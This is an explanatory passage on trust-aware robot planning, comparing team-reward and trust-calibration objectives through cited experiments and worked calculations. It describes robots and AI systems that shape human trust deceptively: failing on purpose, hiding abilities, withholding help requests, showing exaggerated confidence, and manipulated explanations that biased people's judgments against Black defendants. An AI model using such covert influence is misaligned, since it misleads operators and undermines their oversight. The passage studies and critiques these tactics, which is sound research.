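The gain is surprisingly large. The fitted model predicts an average of about 76 points for the policy that ignored trust, and only 79 even for a robot whose operator always had high trust. Luck with the hard objects may explain part of the gap, or these operators may have interrupted the robot more than the first group did.

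The operators also had no other task to leave when they helped the robot. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had operators track a target while supervising a robot, to study how the extra task affects trust and engagement. A request for help would hurt that team's performance more, because it would take the operator away from tracking.

### Higher trust or more accurate trust?

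Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before the second experiment and after working with each policy. The average score was 44.0 at the start, 44.9 after the policy that ignored trust and 50.7 after the trust-aware one. The difference between the two policies was significant (p = 0.034), but the increase from the starting score to the score after the trust-aware policy was not quite significant (p = 0.055).

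These scores show that trust was higher, but not whether it was more accurate. People estimated what percentage of the time the robot would be dependable, malfunction and so on, and the researchers combined 14 such answers into one score. Higher estimates on negative items, such as malfunctioning, lower the score, so a score of 50.7 doesn't mean that people expected the robot to succeed half the time. One item was how often the robot will "function successfully". The researchers could have compared those answers with the true figure, 86% for an even mix of easy and hard objects, but they report only the combined score. To measure resolution, they would have needed separate answers for the two kinds of object.

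The robot was equally capable under both policies, so greater ability can't explain the higher trust. The increase might still be deserved, since a robot that asks for help when it needs it is more dependable, even if it is no more capable. The increase might also have little to do with the requests, because the trust-aware robot attempted hard objects less often and so had fewer chances to fail in front of the operator.

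The robot asks for help only with hard objects, so an operator could learn from its requests that it finds some objects harder than others. But its decision to ask depends on the operator's trust, and its chance of success is 75% with every hard object. An operator who thinks the robot can handle anything will see it attempt hard objects without asking for help until it fails or they interrupt. The pothole drone's warnings went to operators who relied on it too much, whereas these requests go mostly to operators who rely on the robot too little.

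The silence could mislead even an operator who has received several requests, because they may conclude that the robot asks whenever an object is hard. Once the robot estimates that trust has recovered, it stops asking, and the operator may assume that the next hard object it attempts is an easy one, with a 97% chance of success instead of 75%. A robot that labelled every hard object, much as the self-assessing classifier flagged its doubtful labels, would avoid this. It might also score more, because an operator who knew and accepted the 75% figure would have no reason to interrupt, and the robot could earn 1.25 points per hard object instead of 1.

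### Expected behavior first, efficient behavior later

A robot can also win trust by doing what the operator expects, even when it has a better plan. The planner in *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) chooses expected but less efficient behavior while trust is low, then switches to more efficient, surprising behavior once trust is high.

The planner assumes that the robot and the operator have different models of the task, such as different maps of an office. The operator expects the plan that is best on their own map, but the optimal plan is the one that is best on the robot's map, which is correct. The operator either watches the robot, and may stop it, or does something else. Trust has four levels, and the robot knows the current one, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process rather than a partially observable one (POMDP).

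The expected plan always raises trust by one level, up to the maximum. For any other plan, let $\omega$ be the probability that the operator watches at the current level, and $q$ the probability that a watching operator keeps the same trust, which is higher for less surprising plans. The changes in trust then have these probabilities:

$$P(\text{up}) = 1-\omega, \qquad P(\text{same}) = \omega q, \qquad P(\text{down}) = \omega(1-q).$$

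Trust rises when nobody watches because the operator learns only that the robot reached its goal. Zahedi and colleagues set $q$ to 0 for the lowest-cost plan, so an operator who sees it always loses trust, unless trust is already at the lowest level. They later used participants' behavior in their study to estimate $\omega$, the probability that the operator watches, at 72%, 64%, 52% and 23% for the four trust levels, from lowest to highest. This plan therefore keeps trust at the lowest level 72% of the time when it starts there, but lowers it from the highest level only 23% of the time.

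The planner minimizes the long-run cost of the robot's work. An unwatched plan incurs the full cost of carrying it out, but if a plan surprises an operator who is watching, the operator stops it, and the cost is that of the steps already taken plus a penalty for missing the goal. In most settings that Zahedi and colleagues tried, the best policy was to follow the plan the operator expected at the two lower levels of trust and the lowest-cost plan at the two higher ones.

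They tested this policy on students who supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot or label images for an extra 100 points. A completed task earned 100 points, stopping the robot earned 50 and a failed task lost 200. Each level of trust had its own task:

| Task | Cost of expected plan | Cost of cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest trust) | 8 | 6 |
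| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 17 | 8 |
| 4 (highest trust) | 500 | 19 |

Of 79 recruits, 24 worked with the trust-aware robot, 18 with one that always followed the expected plan, 17 with one that always followed the lowest-cost plan, and 20 with one that chose at random. The analysis left out people who had watched three rounds or fewer. The total cost, including the minutes spent watching, averaged 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the one that always followed the expected plan.

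Task 4 explains most of this gap, because six rounds of its expected plan cost 3,000 while six rounds of its lowest-cost plan cost 114. The exact figures are doubtful, since the standard deviation for the always-expected group, 4,045, is larger than ten rounds at these costs could produce. The task costs still imply a large gap, but it doesn't show how much the policy would save where expected behavior is only moderately wasteful.

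By the last round, trust averaged 0.74 out of 1 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took the most efficient route. Trust rose fastest with the robot that always did what people expected, though the difference from the trust-aware robot was not significant.

### What the operator knows by then

Operators who trust this robot are right that it will reach its goal. The planner assumes that the robot's model is correct, and Zahedi and colleagues argue that complete trust is then acceptable and that nothing terrible can happen while the operator isn't watching. On this assumption, a trust level of 0.74 is more accurate than one of 0.39. But people who watched the most efficient plans had good reason to doubt the robot, because three of the four routes were impossible on their map.

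The operators are wrong about how the robot gets there. They have seen it follow their map, which is as inaccurate as it was at the start, but it now follows another one when they are probably not looking. The trust questionnaire covers predictability as well as dependability, and a high predictability rating would be based on behavior the robot has already abandoned. The operators' mistaken belief might do no harm until they have to predict where the robot will be, for example to keep a corridor clear.

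The planning model also lets the robot correct the operator's map. A plan also counts as expected if the robot explains enough for the operator to see why it is best, and the model adds the cost of the explanation to the cost of the plan. In task 4, any explanation with a cost below 481 would have given a lower cost than taking the expected route, and would have left the operator with a better map. The user study didn't include explanations, so the robot could only choose between the two routes.

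Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that a robot's model may be wrong. They propose that a robot uncertain about its model should allow for a small chance of failing while nobody watches, and that such a failure should bring a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust. With a big enough penalty, the robot would avoid building complete trust. But in their model, expected behavior always raises trust, and before any failure, trust falls only when the operator sees a surprising plan. To keep its operator watching, a robot might therefore have to behave strangely in front of them, unless its designer also gave it a way to report its uncertainty.

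## When team reward favors accurate trust and when it does not

Whether accurate trust also yields the highest team reward depends largely on how consistently operators act on their beliefs and how much the stakes vary between decisions. The simple calculations below show both effects. They use the wine glass payoffs and the sigmoid rule for operators' behavior from Chen and colleagues, but the calculations themselves are not from that paper.

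### One object with fixed stakes

A success earns 3 points and a drop loses 9, so leaving the glass to an arm with reliability $p$ earns $12p - 9$ points on average. This breaks even at $p = 0.75$.

An operator who acts strictly on their belief $b$ about the arm's chance of success lets it continue whenever $b$ is above 0.75. If the arm succeeds 80% of the time, the team earns 0.6 points per glass whether the operator believes the rate is 76% or 100%. If they believe it is 74%, they step in and the team earns nothing, although 74% is much closer to the truth than 100%. The belief affects the score only by falling above or below 0.75. An accurate belief is always on the correct side, so no other belief does better, but many inaccurate ones do just as well.

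Operators who follow the sigmoid rule are less consistent. They leave the glass to the arm with probability $S(12b-9)$, so the expected reward is

$$S(12b-9)\,(12p-9).$$

The belief $b$ affects only the first factor, and the arm's reliability $p$ affects only the second. The reward rises with $b$ and is highest at $b = 1$ if $p$ is above 0.75, but it is highest at $b = 0$ if $p$ is below 0.75.

| Arm's reliability | Accurate operator leaves glass to arm | Reward | Belief that earns most | Operator then leaves glass to arm | Reward |
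|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 2.20 | 100% | 95% | 2.29 |
| 80% | 65% | 0.39 | 100% | 95% | 0.57 |
| 70% | 35% | −0.21 | 0% | Almost never | 0.00 |

The false beliefs earn more because they overcome hesitation. An operator who knows that the arm succeeds 80% of the time sees an advantage of only 0.6 points in leaving the glass to it, and often steps in anyway. If the same operator responded five times as strongly to that advantage, they would let the arm continue 95% of the time, as often as someone who believes it always succeeds, because $5 \times 0.6 = 12 \times 1 - 9$. They would not need to believe anything false. A designer could therefore try to make the decision clearer, for example by displaying the arm's 80% success rate next to the 75% that the task requires. Hesitation loses an accurate operator at most 0.28 points per glass on average, whatever the arm's reliability.

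People can show a similar pattern. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people to date paintings, identify cities, detect sarcasm and guess incomes. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw an AI system's advice on the same scale, and could then change their answer. The researchers used data from 246 people to model how people respond to advice, then looked for the way of displaying the system's confidence that would make final answers most accurate. The resulting display exaggerated the system's confidence, even when the system was close to undecided.

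In a test with 50 new people per task, the exaggerated display improved accuracy on nearly all tasks. Among further participants in Britain, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. People had been underusing good advice. For paintings, the system was right about 90% of the time and people alone about 64%, yet people who saw its unmodified advice in the first round reached only 76%.

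Exaggeration doesn't always help. In Li, Yang and colleagues' experiment, where the system identified 70% of cities correctly, people improved less with an overconfident system than with a calibrated one. Exaggeration may help only when the advice is much better than the person's own judgment. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead users and say the method is not yet suitable for practical use. Their participants received no feedback on individual answers, so they had little chance to discover the exaggeration and adjust to it.

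### Varied stakes

A household robot may handle paper cups as well as crystal, so the break-even point changes from one decision to the next. Call it $c$, and suppose that relying on the robot earns $1-c$ if it succeeds and loses $c$ if it fails. The expected reward for relying on it is $p(1-c) - (1-p)c = p - c$. If $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the operator relies on the robot whenever $b$ is above $c$, the average reward per decision is

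$$\int_0^b (p-c)\,dc = pb - \frac{b^2}{2}.$$

This is greatest at $b = p$, where it equals $p^2/2$. Any other belief loses

$$\frac{p^2}{2} - \Big(pb - \frac{b^2}{2}\Big) = \frac{(p-b)^2}{2}.$$

The loss is half the squared gap between trust and reliability, which is what the calibration objective in the first section minimizes. For a robot of fixed reliability, the two objectives therefore favor the same belief. Statisticians have more general versions of this result for scoring rules, which are formulas for grading probability forecasts.

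The loss grows with the square of the error because a larger error causes more bad decisions, and the added ones lose more. An operator who over-trusts the robot wrongly relies on it whenever $c$ lies between $p$ and $b$, and loses $c - p$ each time. Believing the robot infallible loses only 0.02 points per decision if it is right 80% of the time, but 0.245 if it is right 30% of the time.

Varied stakes also remove most of the incentive to exaggerate to a hesitant operator. Suppose that success and failure always differ by 12 points, as with the glass, but that the break-even point varies evenly from 0 to 1. An operator who follows the sigmoid rule relies on the robot with probability $S(12(b-c))$. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time, team reward is then highest when the operator believes it succeeds about 84% of the time, compared with 100% when every decision is about the glass. Exaggeration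 still increases reliance when relying on the robot is the better choice, but now it also increases reliance in decisions with a break-even point above 0.8, where the team would do better without the robot.

Varied stakes have this effect only if some break-even points fall between the operator's belief and the robot's true reliability. In Chen and colleagues' table-clearing task, the break-even points are 0 for a bottle, 0.67 for the can and 0.75 for the glass. An operator who acts strictly on their beliefs would treat an arm they consider 80% reliable the same as one they consider infallible, because both are above all three points. An experiment with so few kinds of decision will often fail to show how much reward a false belief could lose the team in other tasks.

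### Longer partnerships and new tasks

A belief that raises team reward on one task can lower it on the next. Suppose the 80% arm has convinced its operator that it never fails, which adds 0.18 points per glass under the sigmoid rule. The team then starts clearing antique vases, gaining 1 point for a success and losing 9 for a drop. If the arm is also 80% reliable with vases, leaving one to it loses 1 point on average. An accurate operator would leave the vase to the arm 27% of the time and a deceived operator 73%, so the deception loses an average of 0.46 points per vase. Once vases make up more than about 28% of the objects, the deception lowers the team's total reward. A planner can allow for this only if its designer included the vases in its model.

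Planning further ahead does not reliably discourage deception either. A system's planning horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up its reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes how a longer horizon allows kinds of influence that take many steps. It also gives the system more time to recover any reward it gives up at first to influence someone. If the arm had to give up 1 point to create a belief worth 0.18 points per glass, it would have a net gain from the sixth glass onwards.

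The third effect works in the other direction, because planning over a longer horizon can account for delayed harms. Clickbait attracts users at first but makes them lose faith in a system's recommendations, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead shows it, while one that plans further ahead may not. A longer horizon discourages a trust-aware robot from giving bad advice only if the operator would find out that the advice was bad. The card-game adviser gave bad advice when nobody would check it, so it would not lose trust by doing so.

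Honest signals also need time to work. Sagheb and colleagues simulated a person and a robot reaching for objects together. Hiding the robot's abilities was the best policy from fewer starting positions when the task was longer or the simulated person learned faster.

### Where calibration fails as an objective

If a robot drops everything and its operator expects it to, the operator's trust is perfectly calibrated. If another robot succeeds 95% of the time and its operator believes the rate is 90%, the squared gap is 0.0025, which is a worse calibration score. Yet the second robot earns 2.4 points for each glass the operator leaves to it, while the first earns nothing. Calibration measures only how well the operator knows the robot, so a designer who wants a useful robot has to make usefulness a separate objective.

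Trust can also be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, de Visser, Momen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people supervised several uncrewed aircraft. In one condition, one aircraft gave correct recommendations 70% of the time and three always did. People who received information about the aircraft's errors trusted the faulty one least. But they also trusted the three perfect aircraft less, and checked them more often, than people whose aircraft were all perfect. In the older experiments that Lee and See reviewed, distrust of a faulty controller had not spread this way.

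Even if a designer measures the gap separately for each machine and task, a robot can close it without giving the operator honest information. It can lower its reliability to what the operator expects, as the search robot did in effect by giving bad advice to a distrustful operator. It can also use false evidence to make the operator's belief more accurate. Suppose an operator has seen a robot succeed ten times in a row and thinks it never fails, when its true success rate is 80%. If the robot fails twice on purpose, an operator who counts outcomes will put the rate at 10/12, or 83%. This is nearly right, but the operator may have learned the wrong lesson about when the robot fails, because the robot chose when to do so.

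A false display can also produce accurate trust. If operators always subtract ten points from a confidence figure, a robot that is 80% confident could display 90% to give them the correct belief. Vodrahalli and colleagues partly defend their modified display this way, as a nudge for people who don't fully understand what a figure such as 70% means. But a false display would mislead an operator who later learned to read the figures correctly.

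### Telling information from steering

To exclude such methods, a designer must be able to recognize them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organizes earlier definitions of manipulation around four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. One way to check for this incentive is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that passes through the person. Robots that plan around trust have such a path under either objective. With team reward, the path runs from the robot's action through the operator's trust and choices to the score. With a calibration objective, it runs through trust directly to the measure of calibration. An incentive to influence people therefore does not indicate that a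 robot will mislead them.

Intent, in Carroll and colleagues' sense, means that a system plans how its behavior will affect its objective. This is hard to establish for a language model, whose model of the world can't be inspected, and easier for a POMDP planner, whose trust dynamics model is explicit. A researcher could remove the effect of failures on trust from the table-clearing arm's model and run the planner again. The arm would then have no reason to drop bottles, which would show that it drops them to change trust. But a robot that planned honest warnings would also stop giving them if their effect were removed from its model.

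Whether an action harms a person depends on how well off they are compared with how well off they would have been without it. Dropping bottles raises the team's expected score, so by that measure it may benefit the operator, even though it bypasses their judgment. The comparison also needs a sensible baseline, because if any large change from a person's initial state counted as harm, learning something useful would count too.

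These cases differ most clearly in covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which can offer reasons that a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions. Deliberately dropping a bottle works only if the operator thinks it was an accident, but the pothole drone's written warning can still work when the operator knows exactly why it appeared.

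A designer could therefore explain the robot's policy to some operators and check whether its signals still affect them as intended. Asking people whether a system influenced them is less reliable. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may misunderstand how the system works, or say yes because the question suggests it.

### Explanations chosen to change decisions

Covert influence can be effective even when the system's recommendations stay the same. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave people AI recommendations on four tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Each recommendation came with an explanation that scored how much each fact about the case had counted towards it.

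The researchers first trained a neural network on the decisions of 272 people to predict how someone would respond to a given explanation. Then they adjusted the explanation's scores until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The scores still had to support the AI's recommendation overall, but they no longer had to reflect how the AI had reached it.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to bias people against particular groups, for example by leading them to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. This made people's decisions significantly less fair in three of the four tasks, on at least one of two measures. In another experiment, they tried to lead people to the answer given by a method that combines human and AI judgments and is usually more accurate than either alone. This significantly improved accuracy in three tasks. The exception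 was detecting toxic language, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as useful, transparent and satisfying as genuine ones, and their trust in the AI hardly differed. The survey didn't ask whether anything looked wrong, so some participants may have had unreported doubts. Still, a designer could not have used these ratings to tell the helpful manipulation from the harmful one. With the helpful manipulation, people made better decisions while seeing a false account of the AI's reasoning, which shows that team reward can improve in practice without accurate beliefs about the AI.

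### When the operator's opinion counts towards the score

So far, the team's score has been fixed in advance. Some systems instead learn from people's ratings or choices, so they can also raise their score by changing what people approve of. Carroll and colleagues (2024) model this by letting a person's evaluation of each event depend on the person's current beliefs, preferences and emotions, all of which the system can influence. They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which of the person's evaluations count, such as those made at the time, those the person would make initially, or those they would make at the end. Every objective either leaves room for undesirable influence or can make the system too cautious to be useful.

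A robot that maximized its operator's final rating would have the most freedom to manipulate, because the operator's earlier objections wouldn't count. But if it used only the initial evaluation, it would keep serving the operator's old preferences after they changed. For example, an operator who at first wanted the robot to stay away from glasses might change their mind after seeing it handle them well.

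One of the eight objectives forbids the system from changing how the person's evaluations would have developed without it. In most of the paper's examples, this makes doing nothing the only acceptable policy. A similar ban on influencing trust would be just as impractical for a robot, since the operator's trust can rise just from seeing it succeed. Another objective allows influence, but requires the outcome to be at least as good as the outcome of doing nothing, according to every evaluation the person could come to hold. An honest warning about the glass could meet this requirement if the operator would welcome it both before and after learning how often the arm drops glasses.

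### Combining the objectives

The simplest combination subtracts a penalty for inaccurate trust from the team's reward. For the 80% arm and the glass, the robot would maximize

$$0.6\,S(12b-9) - \lambda(b-0.8)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on accuracy. If the robot could choose the operator's belief freely, it would choose 100% at a weight of 0, 99% at a weight of 1, 86% at 10 and 81% at 100. No finite weight makes 80% the best choice, because the squared penalty is almost flat near the truth while the reward is still rising.

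A penalty on the absolute gap, $|b-p|$, works better here. If it deducts at least 0.027 points for each percentage point of error, the accurate belief is the best one at every level of reliability. The 0.027 figure applies only to the glass and the sigmoid rule, but the shape of the penalty matters on other tasks too.

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, built a robot with such a combined objective. It earned reward for the task and an extra reward for bringing the person's belief about its abilities closer to the truth. They measured accuracy by the overlap between two probability distributions. For an action that can only succeed or fail, the overlap is

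$$\min(b,p) + \min(1-b,1-p) = 1 - |b-p|,$$

so their reward amounts to a penalty on the absolute gap. The robot also had a separate estimate for each kind of action, which allowed it to represent resolution.

Each person filled a shopping list with the robot over five rounds. Only the person knew the list. The robot couldn't pick up small sweets, but it could hover over them to show this. The person couldn't pick up the cleaning products. Half of the yellow cups had faults that were invisible in normal light, so the person picked a good one 50% of the time, while the robot did so 80% of the time.

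Of the 28 participants, 24 provided usable data. Their judgments of whether the robot was better or worse than they were at picking each item became more accurate. Those who worked with the combined robot also earned significantly more over the last three rounds than those who worked with a standard planner, and trusted their robot more. But the standard planner had neither a model of what the robot or the person could do nor a reward for accuracy, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the extra reward from that of a better model.

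The planner's formal model also allows the robot to teach by failing deliberately. Lee and colleagues suggest using gestures that indicate an inability instead, as their robot did with the sweets. The designers added this restriction because a reward for accurate beliefs doesn't by itself prevent a robot from deliberately failing at something it can do.

The designer can also maximize team reward subject to a limit on the gap, such as five percentage points for each kind of object. The robot will use as much of the gap as the limit allows. With the 80% arm and a hesitant operator, it would aim for a belief of 85%, which raises the reward from 0.39 to 0.46 points per glass. A new operator may start well outside the limit, so the designer must also decide how quickly the robot has to bring their belief within it. Like the penalty, the limit restricts only the final belief, not how the robot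 produces it.

A ban on false signals directly restricts how the robot can influence trust. The robot may choose the order of its tasks and report its record, but it must always do its best and never display a figure it has reason to think is wrong. The table-clearing arm could still start with the bottles, but it could not drop them on purpose. With the glass, the team would lose at most 0.28 points per attempt compared with the false belief that yields the most reward, provided the robot could give the operator an accurate belief by honest means.

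A robot can still mislead by choosing which true signals to give, like the robot that stopped asking for help with hard objects once it estimated that trust had recovered. A designer could also require the robot to report its reliability before any attempt where the operator's mistaken belief about it would change their decision. This rule and the ban both depend on the robot estimating its own reliability well.

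### A test that measured beliefs

Sagheb and colleagues' tower-building experiment comes close to comparing the two objectives directly. One robot followed the policy that maximized the team's score, while the other earned a bonus for actions that revealed whether it could pick up large blocks. Thirteen people built eight towers each with a robot arm, and said after each tower whether the robot could pick up any block or only small ones.

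Participants were right 75% of the time with the robot that earned the bonus and 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, with the robot that hid its ability. Yet they scored significantly more with the robot that hid its ability.

The scoring rules explain much of this. The team gained half a point when the person and the robot picked the same block and lost half a point when they didn't, so a mismatch left the team a full point worse off than a match. Each large block added only 0.1, and a tower had six blocks, so large blocks could add at most 0.6 points. Predicting the robot's next choice therefore mattered much more to the score than knowing what it could lift. The robot that hid its ability chose the same block whether or not it could lift large ones, which probably made it easier to anticipate.

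Pagliarani and colleagues make a related distinction between legible motion, which reveals a robot's goal, and predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects. They note that exaggerating a movement can make it more legible but less predictable. In the tower task, the robot that showed its partners more about its abilities may likewise have been harder to coordinate with, because they may have been less able to predict its next move.

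The experiment confirms that the objectives can conflict, but it does not show how often they do, because the researchers chose a task in which they had calculated that hiding the robot's ability was the better strategy. Participants also chose between two kinds of robot rather than estimating the robot's chance of success.

A fuller test would give several robots the same model of the operator and vary only whether the objective is team reward, calibration or a combination. Operators would estimate the robot's chance of success with each kind of object, and later face new objects with different stakes. If the calculations above are right, the robot built only for team reward would do best while every decision had the same break-even point, but would lose most of its advantage with the new objects.
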